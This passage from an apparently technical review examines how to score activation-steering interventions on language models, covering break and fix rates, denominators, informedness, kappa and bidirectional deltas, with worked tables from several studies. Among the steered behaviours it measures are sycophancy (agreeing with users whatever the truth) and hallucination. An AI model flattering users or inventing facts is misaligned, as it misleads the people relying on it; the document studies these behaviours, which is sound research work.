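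The 1.4 per cent bound is valid for the router and vector together, on questions like those in the test. But the router left 205 of the 211 decisions unsteered, and those are evidence of how rarely it fires, not of what the vector does. A no-op would also have broken 0 of the 211 decisions, giving the same bound. If steering had broken all six decisions it was applied to, the overall break rate would still have been only 2.8 per cent.

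This vector can do damage. When Li and Li removed the router and steered every decision in which Qwen3-8B had chosen a tool call, they broke 29 of 176 correct decisions (16.5 per cent), and the net gain within the channel fell from 38 to 13. At that rate, six exposed decisions would all stay correct about a third of the time.

| Model | Exposed right decisions | Breaks | Overall break rate | Exposed break rate | Upper bound on exposed rate |
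|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 of 264 | 52 | 19.7% | 55.9% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 of 214 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 211 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 39.3% |

Qwen3-8B has the lowest break rate on either denominator, but the evidence that steering rarely breaks the decisions it touches is much stronger for Qwen3-4B, even though steering broke one of that model's decisions. In the third sealed model, Gemma-2-9B, steering broke one of 11 exposed decisions, which gives an upper bound of 36.4 per cent on the break rate. A study needs at least 59 exposed right decisions with no breaks, or 93 with one, to show that the exposed break rate is below 5 per cent. None of these models comes close to either count.

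### Where the changed answers go

With four possible actions, a model that abandons a wrong one has three places to go, and two of them are wrong.

Li and Li illustrate this with one change in Phi-3.5-mini's behaviour, from calling a flight-search tool to asking the user for more information. If the user forgot to name a departure city, the change corrects an error. If the user wants something the tool can't provide, the model should decline, so asking replaces one error with another. If the request was complete, the change replaces a correct decision with an error. Accuracy counts these three cases as +1, 0 and −1. Of the 153 errors that changed on Phi-3.5-mini, 107 became the right action, a target-hit rate of 69.9 per cent, and the other 46 became different errors.

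Net gain does not count sideways moves. On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li compared their vector with a simpler method that shifts the scores of the four possible actions directly. The net gains were almost identical, at 40 for the vector and 39 for the score shift. The vector produced 38 arrivals and 14 sideways moves, a target-hit rate of 73.1 per cent. The score shift produced 37 arrivals and 21 sideways moves, a rate of 63.8 per cent. The difference in sideways moves could easily be chance (p = 0.19), and Li and Li do not claim that either method is better.

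If all errors are equally bad, a sideways move from one wrong answer to another does no harm, and it is right to leave it out of net gain. In practice, an unnecessary question may only annoy the user, while an unnecessary tool call could book a flight. The new answer also matters when someone claims that steering repaired a particular mistake, because a disturbance that only moves the model away from its first choice will sometimes produce the right answer by luck.

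The share of changed wrong answers that become right can be compared with the share expected from picking another option at random. *GeoPID* (2026), which studies steering in models that take images as well as text, examines 678 wrong answers that changed on questions with at least three options. Of these, 74.0 per cent became right, compared with the 34.1 per cent expected from random choice. That is good evidence that the intervention did more than make the models abandon their original answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for one correction to models whose multiple-choice answers change when the options are reordered. The correction made many of these answers stable, but about two in five of the stabilised answers were wrong.

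The target-hit rate can overrate very selective methods, because an intervention that changes only one error and happens to fix it scores 100 per cent. Dividing arrivals by all errors in the channel accounts for the errors left unchanged. On that measure, the three sealed models score much lower: 43.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 29.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 17.7 per cent for Gemma-2-9B.

### Random, reversed and misplaced vectors

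A push of the same size in any direction could also produce a positive net gain. To test this, Li and Li drew 59 random directions for each sealed model and applied them at the same strength and through the same router as the real vector. On Qwen3-8B, the best random direction had a target gain of 2.3 per cent, against 27.6 per cent for the real vector. No random direction matched the real vector on any of the three models. The p-value is calculated by adding one to the number of random directions that do at least as well as the real vector, then dividing by 60, so here it is 1/60, or 0.017. With 59 draws it cannot be lower, however large the real effect.

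In two more controls on Qwen3-8B, reversing the vector moved at most one error away from its original action, and adding the real vector at layer 26 instead of layer 21 gave a target gain of 5.7 per cent.

The older experiments, scored by net gain, show why such controls are necessary.

| Model | Real vector | Random directions | Reversed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | +55 | +14 | +14 |
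| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | mean +25, best +50 | +16 |
| Mistral-7B | +12 | mean +29 | +19 |

Random directions produced net gains on all three models, probably because the router applies them mostly to wrong answers, so a disturbance can correct more answers than it can spoil. On Mistral-7B, 17 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the real vector, and on Llama-3.1-8B, as many as five of 20 did. Li and Li conclude that neither result is good evidence that the chosen direction caused the corrections.

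On Phi-3.5-mini, by contrast, the real vector clearly beat its controls. Adding it at the wrong layer cut the net gain to 3, and a vector from a different channel produced a net loss of 17. But these controls test what caused the improvement and don't measure the damage. The same vector broke 52 of the 93 right decisions it was applied to.

### What the licence certifies

Li and Li allow a claim of "repair" only when a result meets ten conditions that they fixed before the first sealed test. There must be at least 30 errors in the channel. The target gain and the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval must be above zero, and the target-hit rate and the lower end of its 95 per cent interval must be above 50 per cent. The real vector must beat the random directions at p ≤ 0.05. The overall break rate and its upper bound must be at most 5 per cent. Finally, a push of zero strength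 must reproduce the baseline exactly, and nothing must have gone wrong in the run.

Qwen3-8B met all ten conditions. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B each failed two, because the confidence intervals for their target gains included zero and those for their target-hit rates extended below 50 per cent. The two Qwen3 models had net gains of 40 and 39, so aggregate scores would hardly have separated them. When Li and Li applied simpler rules to nine of their results after the fact, all nine passed a rule that required only a positive net gain, but only one met the full set of conditions.

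A no-op would fail this test because its target gain is zero, but it would pass both conditions on damage. The condition on the upper bound is always met when there are no breaks. Li and Li computed that bound by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the observed decisions. If none of the observed decisions broke, none of the resampled ones did either, so the bound is always zero. Li and Li acknowledge this and point out that the exact bound of 1.4 per cent would also have passed.

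More importantly, they admit that the licence depends on the overall break rate. They had fixed that denominator in advance for Qwen3-8B, and began recording the exposed rate in their formal results only with the later Qwen3-4B run. Changing the rule afterwards would have defeated the purpose of fixing it, so they kept it and published both rates. They state that no model in the study has shown an exposed break rate below 5 per cent, and that if the rule required one, their one success would become a fourth refusal. That count seems to include a model they had stopped before steering.

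The conditions also set no minimum benefit. An intervention that fixed ten of Qwen3-8B's 87 errors and changed nothing else would pass all ten conditions, as long as random directions did no better than they did in the actual test. Li and Li suggest that a future version require a minimum effect and account for how many errors the router reaches.

### When each denominator is the right one

The overall break rate suits someone deciding whether to switch on the whole system, including the router, for inputs like those in the test. A destructive vector may do little total harm if it is rarely used, and good routing deserves credit. On Qwen3-4B, removing the router raised the number of breaks from one to six, while the number of arrivals stayed at 37.

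Research on models that may decline to answer supports using the wide denominator when comparing systems. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends dividing errors by accepted predictions when telling a patient how far to trust an accepted prediction. For comparing systems across many thresholds, it recommends dividing by all cases, because counting only accepted predictions ignores the cases a system turned away. Switching to a measure based on all cases substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the paper's six datasets.

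The exposed break rate better describes the vector's own effect and what happens to a user whose request triggers it. It also matters when the router exposes a different share of right decisions. If that share rose from the 3 per cent exposed on Qwen3-8B to 30 per cent in a new setting, the same exposed break rate would produce ten times the overall damage.

Safety summaries in drug trials normally cover only people who received at least one dose, according to guidance published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, which also asks researchers to define the denominator in their protocol. The guidance warns that when a trial is meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, including people who didn't follow the treatment is generally not cautious, because they tend to shrink any difference between the groups. A claim that steering preserves right answers is also a claim that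 something is no worse, and including answers that were never steered shrinks the apparent damage in the same way.

The exposed rate can mislead too. On Gemma-2-9B, removing the router increased the number of breaks from one to four but lowered the exposed break rate from 9.1 per cent (1 of 11) to 2.1 per cent (4 of 188). Someone who looked only at the exposed rate would prefer the version that did more damage. The 9.1 per cent is also very imprecise because it comes from a single break among 11 decisions.

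Some evaluations pool so many outcomes that readers can't recover either rate from the headline result. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) steers only when a detector predicts a mistake. Across six models, this cut unnecessary tool calls from 13.1 to 2.6 per cent of the prompts where no tool applied, and raised accuracy on prompts that needed a tool from 68.9 to 83.1 per cent. A method that did nothing could not have produced those improvements. But the accuracy figure covers both flagged and unflagged prompts, and combines the calls that steering corrected with any it spoiled, so many different amounts of damage could produce the same 14.2-point gain.

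Publishing the counts solves most of this. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) does so in a related experiment, which replaces a correct table in the prompt with an incorrect one and measures how often a model switches from the right answer to the one the incorrect table implies. The paper reports this both for all questions where the two answers differ and for only those the model first got right. It prints the numerators and denominators, and lists switches to any other wrong answer separately. A steering paper could likewise print the numbers of breaks, exposed right answers and all right answers, so that readers can work out both rates and their upper bounds.

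## Scores that weight both classes equally

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published three months of tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast "tornado"** | 28 | 72 |
| **Forecast "no tornado"** | 23 | 2,680 |

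Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6 per cent. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy therefore ranked Finley, who predicted more than half of the tornadoes, below a forecaster who would have predicted none.

The logician C. S. Peirce published a remedy that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a share i of the predictions and that someone guessing at random had made the rest. If the guesser says "tornado" a share q of the time, the forecasts catch i + (1 − i)q of the tornadoes and raise false alarms on (1 − i)q of the other occasions. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves i:

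i = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley did as well as if an infallible forecaster had made 52 per cent of his predictions. Always forecasting "no tornado" gives a hit rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 0, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0. Later researchers rediscovered the formula several times. In medicine it is called Youden's J, after a 1950 article on diagnostic tests, and in machine learning it is often called informedness.

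### Equal scores for forecasts without skill

Always forecasting "tornado" also scores zero on Peirce's measure (1 − 1), and forecasting one at random a tenth of the time scores zero on average (0.1 − 0.1). In 1992, Gandin and Murphy called a score equitable if every constant forecast and every kind of random guessing earns the same expected score. Accuracy is far from equitable, since on Finley's data never forecasting a tornado scores 98.2 per cent and always forecasting one scores 1.8 per cent.

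Their definition also required the score to be a weighted sum of the four counts. *Equitability revisited* argues that this requirement is independent of the other and that evaluators can safely drop it. It also shows that some scores are equitable only in large samples. Gilbert's alternative to accuracy, now called the equitable threat score, gives random guessing slightly more than zero on average, though less than 0.01 with more than about 30 forecasts. Other scores need far more data. One of them gives random guessing an average of around −0.5 even with 1,000 forecasts, when the event happens 2 per cent of the time, about as often as Finley's tornadoes.

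### Fix rate minus break rate

To apply Peirce's formula to an intervention, treat a wrong baseline answer as the tornado and a changed answer as the forecast. On yes/no questions, a fix is then a hit and a break is a false alarm, so

informedness of the changes = fix rate − break rate

A no-op scores zero, and so does an intervention that reverses every answer, because the reversal fixes every error and breaks every right answer. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) makes the same point about decision rules in general: acting on every case separates the classes no better than acting on none. The result is different for questions with more than two options, because a random change always spoils a right answer but only sometimes corrects a wrong one. With four options, changing 30 per cent of answers to a different option at random would fix about 10 per cent of errors and break 30 per cent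 of right answers, for a score of −0.20.

In the running example, intervention A scores 0, B scores 0.02 and C scores 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Net gain had put C last. The results of Sakib and colleagues also change order:

| Method | Records | Net gain | Fix rate minus break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective prompt | all | −83 | 16.9 points |
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | all | +201 | 16.4 points |
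| Clinical prompt | all | −126 | 10.1 points |
| Step-by-step prompt | all | −6,206 | −11.8 points |
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | about 70% | +146 | 16.5 points |
| FairSteer | about 70% | +19 | 9.5 points |
| CAA | about 70% | +3 | 1.7 points |

Ranked by informedness, the objective prompt moves from a net loss to first place, and CAA, which had a small net gain, falls far behind it. The rankings differ because net gain measures whether a hospital would have had more right answers on these records, while informedness measures what a researcher may want to know, which is how much more likely the method was to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. The objective prompt did distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but not well enough to reach the break-even ratio on these records.

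When one class is very large, its error rate barely affects the score. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Peirce's score approaches the hit rate when events are rare. Finley's false alarms lowered his score by only 2.6 points, although 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were wrong.

The prompt's narrow lead over Trajectory-Guided Steering also depends on the steering strength, which the researchers set to 0.50 for its net gain. At 0.75, their method scores 22.0 points and still has a net gain of +174, so it beats the prompt on both measures. Tuning by informedness would raise the strength to 1.00, which scores 25.4 points but has a net gain of only +21.

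### Converting rates to a deployment mix

With the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, readers can apply published fix and break rates to a mix of right and wrong answers that the researchers never tested. Accuracy stays the same when the unsteered model's share of errors in deployment is

e = break rate / (fix rate + break rate)

The table applies this to three of the clinical methods, with changes in percentage points.

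| Method | Breaks even at | e = 3% | e = 13% | e = 30% | e = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective prompt | 14.9% | −2.9 | −0.5 | +3.6 | +10.9 |
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | 6.8% | −0.7 | +1.2 | +4.4 | +10.1 |
| CAA | 13.0% | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +1.1 |

The 13 per cent column is close to the actual records. The objective prompt overtakes Trajectory-Guided Steering only when the baseline is wrong on more than about 45 per cent of questions. When the baseline is wrong on exactly half the questions, the change in accuracy is half the fix rate minus half the break rate, so ranking by informedness is the same as ranking by accuracy on such a set.

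The mix of right and wrong baseline answers also affects how far to trust an individual change. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, which simulated 500,000 tables of test results, illustrates the same effect in medicine, where a disease's prevalence changes the chance that a positive result is correct but not the test's sensitivity or specificity. On the clinical records, a little under half of the answers that the objective prompt changed between right and wrong were fixes. With equal numbers of right and wrong baseline answers, the same rates of fixing and breaking answers would make about 85 per cent of those changes fixes.

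This conversion assumes that the rates stay the same when the mix changes, but that is doubtful because the rates vary across the 16 diseases. If the new errors come mostly from one disease, that disease's own rates are a better guide than the average.

### When every answer falls into one class

Strong steering can make a model give the same answer to everything. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) chose their metrics partly to catch this. Their method, SWAI, raises the scores of words typical of a target style as the model writes, and another language model judges whether the text has that style. They report Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation alongside accuracy, and explain that kappa penalises methods whose outputs collapse into a single class.

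Four scores commonly serve this purpose:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each class that the model gets right. On two classes it equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks models exactly as informedness does.
- F1 for a class is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct answers in that class, FP counts answers wrongly placed in it and FN counts the ones missed. Macro-F1 averages this over the classes.
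- Cohen's kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected if the model gave the same number of each answer at random.
- The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the model's answers and the correct ones, with both coded as 0 or 1.

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The unsteered model correctly identifies 40 of them and wrongly flags 60 healthy patients, so 900 of its answers are correct. One intervention changes nothing, another makes every answer "No", and a third makes every answer "Yes".

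| | No-op | Always "No" | Always "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| Informedness of the answers | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Net gain | 0 | +20 | −820 |
| Fix rate minus break rate | 0 | +0.56 | −0.56 |

The Matthews correlation for a constant answer is undefined (0/0), but software usually reports it as zero. Macro-F1 isn't equitable, because it gives the two constant answers very different scores. Unlike accuracy, though, it scores both below the no-op here.

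Kappa and the Matthews correlation are zero for a model that always gives the same answer, but for any other model they depend on the class mix. If only 1 per cent of patients had the disease and the model kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, kappa would fall from 0.39 to 0.11 and the Matthews correlation to 0.17, while informedness would stay at 0.43. The three scores also differ for Finley's forecasts, at 0.52 for informedness, 0.36 for kappa and 0.38 for the Matthews correlation. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle had worked out the kappa figure by 1888, long before Cohen, and added that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value".

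An and colleagues report a clear case of collapse in their toxicity test, which asks for toxic text on some prompts and harmless text on others. When they simply told the model what to write, it produced toxic text on 0.5 per cent of the prompts that called for it and on none of the others. Accuracy was 50.25 per cent, which implies that half the prompts had a toxic target, and informedness was 0.005. SWAI's accuracy was 78.33 per cent, but its precision and recall imply that only about 35 per cent of its targets were toxic, so always writing harmless text would have scored about 65 per cent. If half the targets had been toxic, the same error rates would have given SWAI an accuracy of about 69 per cent. The 28-point gap in accuracy therefore overstates SWAI's advantage over prompting, though its informedness of 0.38 is still much higher.

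Two more of their results probably don't show collapse, though they look like it. DExperts, an older method, scored 0.000 on both kappa and the Matthews correlation when steering text toward a reading level, with accuracies of 35.06 per cent on one model and 15.58 per cent on another. If the judge had put every text in the same one of the three levels, average recall would be one third. Instead, average precision is one third and average recall is one third of the accuracy, which happens when every text has the same target level and the judge's labels vary. Kappa is then zero at any accuracy below 100 per cent, so these zeros are weak evidence of how well DExperts steers.

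### Scoring the answers or scoring the changes

The last row of the hypothetical table shows that fix rate minus break rate can reward an intervention that destroys the model's ability to detect the disease. Always answering "No" scores +0.56, more than intervention C, because it corrects 60 of the model's 100 errors (all the false alarms) and spoils only 40 of its 900 right answers (all the correct diagnoses of the disease).

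This can happen on any set of yes/no questions. Always answering yes and always answering no together fix every error once and break every right answer once, so their scores add up to zero. Unless both score zero, one of them beats doing nothing. The formula is equitable toward interventions that change answers at random, but not toward those that give the same answer every time.

The constant push that Sakib and colleagues used as a control shows the problem in real data. At its strongest setting toward "Yes", it fixed 1,198 of roughly 2,200 errors (about 54%) and broke 4,015 of roughly 15,000 right answers (about 27%). The difference gives it a score of about 27 points, higher than Trajectory-Guided Steering gets at any strength they list. All eight versions of the push score above zero, even though they all lowered accuracy.

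Evaluators can catch this by computing informedness on the final answers and subtracting the unsteered model's value. Steering that does nothing then scores zero, and both constant answers in the example score −0.43. But the score doesn't show how many answers changed. If steering corrects 20 missed diagnoses and makes the model miss 20 it had caught, the hit rate and the score stay the same. To see those changes, evaluators need the fix and break counts, preferably split by the correct answer.

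Some tests are designed to give no credit for always giving the same answer. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses some images with a lesion erased and others with a control edit. Its score is the share of erased images for which the model denies seeing a lesion, minus the same share for the control edits. A model that always denies seeing a lesion scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does any model that denies it equally often after both kinds of edit.

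### When the smaller class has only a few items

Equal weighting makes each item in a small class count heavily. If the unsteered model makes only five errors in 1,000 answers, each fix adds 20 percentage points to the fix rate, while each break adds only about 0.1 points to the break rate, so one lucky fix cancels out 199 breaks. The fix rate is also imprecise. An intervention that fixes two of the five errors has a fix rate of 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 5 to 85 per cent.

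When answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√( f(1 − f)/E + b(1 − b)/R )

where f and b are the fix and break rates, E is the number of baseline errors and R the number of baseline-right answers. For intervention C, with 100 errors and 900 right answers, it is 0.05, so the score of 0.35 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.45. The 100 errors account for about 98 per cent of the variance. Adding thousands of questions that the model already answers correctly would hardly narrow the interval, whereas collecting more of its errors would.

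If the baseline makes no errors, the fix rate is 0/0 and the score is undefined. The intervention can still break answers, so the break rate is still worth reporting on its own. Replacing the missing fix rate with zero would make the intervention look as if it had failed to fix errors when there were none to fix. Averaging scores over many small categories causes the same problem, because a category with two errors counts as much as one with 200.

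### The objection to equal weighting

Equal weighting can favour an intervention, such as C, that makes more answers wrong. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) accept this trade-off when choosing a judge, a model or person who labels whether answers violate a rule, to compare how often different models break that rule. The difference between two models' violation rates, as measured by the judge's labels, equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's informedness, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. A judge with higher informedness therefore preserves more of the difference.

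In one example, 83 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A has an informedness of 0.61 and makes 153 mistakes, while Judge B has an informedness of 0.49 and makes 105. Judge A is the better choice for comparing models, but Judge B is better for labeling individual responses if all mistakes are equally bad.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that the relative weight the index implicitly gives to missed cases and false alarms depends on how common the disease is. A missed case counts as much as three false alarms when a quarter of people are ill, but only a third as much as one false alarm when three quarters are ill. Smits doubts that a cancer doctor would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

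The same applies to interventions. Multiplying fix rate minus break rate by the number of baseline errors gives fixes − breaks × e/(1 − e), which is the earlier penalised score with k = e/(1 − e). On the clinical records k is about 0.15, so a break counts about a seventh as much as a fix. If the baseline were wrong only 2 per cent of the time, a break would count a forty-ninth as much. Few hospitals would choose this weighting, because the better the unsteered model is, the less the score penalises each correct answer that steering breaks.

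Smits accepts the index for some uses, such as screening for a rare disease, where a false alarm leads only to a doctor's appointment. He objects to using it by default, without considering how much harm each kind of error does. According to Murphy, the short article in which Peirce introduced his score also gave a separate formula for the average profit per prediction. In Finley's counts, 28 tornado warnings came true and 72 did not, so issuing the forecasts was better than never forecasting a tornado if the benefit of a correct warning was more than about 2.6 times the harm of a false alarm.

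## Steering in both directions and measuring the difference

The scores described so far compare a steered model with an unsteered one. Researchers can also steer the same model in both directions, adding a vector in one run and subtracting it in another, and compare the results. The difference between the two results is called the bidirectional delta. If a model flatters its users more with the vector added and less with it subtracted, the vector is probably related to flattery.

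### The delta and the slope

Let m(λ) be a model's average score for some behaviour when researchers add the vector at strength λ, so that m(0) is the unsteered score. Then

delta = m(λ) − m(−λ)

On questions with two options, m can be the average probability p of the option that shows the behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses this version to find the layer at which each of seven behaviours responds most. m can also be the log-odds of that option, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals the model's raw score (logit) for that option minus its raw score for the other. A third choice is the share of decisions that show the behaviour. The delta is then the number of decisions that adding the vector flips toward the behaviour, plus the number that subtracting it flips away, minus any flips the wrong way, all divided by the number of questions.

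A steering method that does nothing gets the same score in both runs, so the difference between them is zero whether the behaviour appears in 5 per cent of answers or 95 per cent.

Any shift that both signs share also cancels. That helps when almost any disturbance would make a model refuse more often, but it can hide a large effect. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil et al., 2026) steered models with sentences in the prompt instead of vectors. In one case, the model DeepSeek had to save either five young people or six old ones, and by default it saved the larger group. It saved the young in five of eight trials after a sentence favouring them, and in six of eight after a sentence favouring the old. The delta is 5/8 − 6/8 = −1/8, close to zero, although both sentences moved the model toward saving the young.

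Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a related measure called steerability. They record the average logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line and report its slope. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is a weighted sum of deltas. Writing D(λ) for the delta at strength λ,

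slope = [1.5·D(1.5) + D(1) + 0.5·D(0.5)] / 7

Steering that does nothing has a slope of zero, and a shift that is the same in both steering directions still cancels out. Because the formula doesn't include the unsteered score, the slope can't show whether the model moved up from its baseline, down from it or both. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still measures steerability this way.

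Class imbalance can also affect the delta of an intervention that changes the model's output. Suppose a vector only pushes the model toward the letter A. If A marks the target behaviour in half the questions, the gains and losses in log-odds cancel. If A marks it in 90 per cent of them, the average delta is 80 per cent of the shift toward A, and the vector appears to promote the behaviour. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters to prevent this, but still found that vectors often worked better when the target answer had a particular letter. That letter varied between datasets.

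### Large differences with no changed decision

Suppose a model's log-odds for an answer are +3, a probability of 95.3 per cent. Adding a vector raises them to +5 (99.3 per cent), and subtracting it lowers them to +1 (73.1 per cent). The delta, the difference between the two steered values, is 4, but the model prefers the same answer in all three cases. On another question, the log-odds start at +0.1. Adding the vector raises them to +0.3, and subtracting it lowers them to −0.1, which changes the model's preferred answer even though the delta is only 0.4.

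Shifts like the larger one dominate averages of log-odds. Success thresholds can have the same weakness. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts steering as effective on a prompt if the logit difference moves at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but acknowledges that nobody has established how large a shift must be to matter. A shift of 0.2 raises an answer's probability from 50 to 55 per cent, but from 95.3 per cent only to 96.1.

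Changes in confidence can still have practical effects. If an application samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, a fall from 99.3 to 73.1 per cent raises the share of opposite answers from less than one in a hundred to more than one in four. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The steered model still wrote that it would wait, so a flip count based on the written answer would have recorded no change. But at the point where it named its choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, whereas "immediate" was not among the unsteered model's ten most likely tokens.

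### When a behaviour has little room to rise

A behaviour that appears in 98 per cent of answers can rise by at most 2 percentage points but can fall by 98. Suppose adding a vector leaves the rate at 98 per cent and subtracting it cuts the rate to 38. The delta, which is the difference between those two rates, is 60 points. A second behaviour starts at 50 per cent, rises to 80 when its vector is added and falls to 20 when the vector is subtracted. Its delta is also 60 points, although its vector can both increase and suppress the behaviour, while the first vector can only suppress.

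Using log-odds changes how large the asymmetry looks. Starting from a probability of 98 per cent, adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability by 1.7 points, to 99.7 per cent, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 11.1 points, to 86.9 per cent. Log-odds are better for comparing the strength of the pushes, and probabilities are better for describing what users would see.

The ceiling returns, however, when researchers estimate log-odds by counting answers. If all 100 answers show the behaviour, the estimated odds are infinite, so Blandfort and colleagues add 0.5 to both the count of answers that show it and the count that don't before dividing. With that correction, the log-odds of a behaviour seen in 98 of 100 trials can rise by only about 1.6 but fall by about 9.0.

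Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tried to allow for the baseline. They put statements typical of a persona into the prompt and measured how far each model moved in each direction. They call the distance from a model's starting point to an extreme its steering capacity, and some models had almost none in one direction. With a single statement, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 toward the positive extreme and 0.56 toward the negative one, where 1 is the distance between the two extremes. They divide by that whole distance rather than by the steering capacity, so a model that starts near an extreme still can't score highly in that direction.

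Another solution is to test each direction only on questions where the model has not already given the answer that steering pushes toward. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with reasoning models that decide whether to call a tool. They pushed toward a tool call on 100 questions where the model had not made one, and away from it on 100 where it had. On the *When2Call* benchmark, at the highest steering strength, Qwen3-4B changed its decision on 62 per cent of the first set and 49 per cent of the second.

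Separate rates also showed that stronger steering on another model, GLM-Z1-9B, increased flips in only one direction. As the strength tripled, the flip rate toward tool calls on *When2Call* rose from 3 to 13 to 21 per cent, while the rate away from them stayed flat at 10, 9 and 11 per cent. The totals of 13, 22 and 32 would have looked like a steady improvement in control overall.

Ceilings don't explain every one-way effect. Blandfort and colleagues looked at cases where the model's choices were statistically indistinguishable from an even split before any attempt to influence them. In 44.4 per cent of these cases on a test about whom to save, and 39.3 per cent on a test of social bias, it was significantly easier to shift the choices in one direction than the other. Of all the statistically significant effects, 17.7 per cent on the first test and 10.5 per cent on the second went against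 the intended direction. Activation steering may not show the same rates, but an even baseline doesn't guarantee equal control in both directions.

### Reporting each direction, the average or the smaller

The rise when researchers add the vector is m(λ) − m(0), and the fall when they subtract it is m(0) − m(−λ). These sum to the delta, so their average is half the delta and adds no information. The smaller of the two does add information, because it is positive only if both interventions had the intended effect.

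Raj's tests of free-form writing show how much the choice matters. He steered four models on 24 prompts per behaviour, and another language model scored each response from 0 to 4. The last four columns below are calculated from his averages.

| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Rise when added | Fall when subtracted | Delta | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | +0.48 | +0.94 | 1.42 | +0.48 |
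| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | −0.11 | +0.37 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | +0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |

Sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the truth) moved in the intended direction in both runs. Refusal has a positive delta even though neither run made the model refuse more. For hallucination, both runs made the model invent more, by about the same amount, so the delta is near zero, as it would be if steering had done nothing.

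The smaller value would be the right main figure to report for a claim of two-way control. It would be a poor measure of a vector meant only to suppress a behaviour, since at a baseline of 98 per cent it could never exceed 2 points. Chance variation in the answers also biases it downward. With 50 separate responses in each of the three conditions and a behaviour that appears 26 per cent of the time, a vector with no effect would score about −6 points on average, because the smaller of two changes that differ from zero only by chance is usually negative.

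Reporting both directions avoids these problems and lets researchers tune each direction separately. Raj chose a steering strength for each direction, with zero as an option, while limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on general benchmarks. Under his strictest limit, zero, meaning no steering, was the best setting in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. In a combined score, a gain in the other direction could have hidden this.

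### Average effects and individual answers

A single steering run can also suppress the opposing answer without promoting the target. A logit difference rises if the target answer becomes more likely, but it rises as well if both answers become less likely and the opposing one falls further.

Pres and colleagues designed their 2024 test to tell these apart. They took 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour and had GPT-4 write one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it. Then they measured the likelihood Llama 2 7B Chat assigned to each continuation with and without steering, and reported the two changes as a pair. The table shows the results for the quarter of samples where the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest, and its last column adds the two changes.

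| Intervention | Rise in matching text | Fall in opposing text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| CAA, against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| CAA, for myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CAA, for corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

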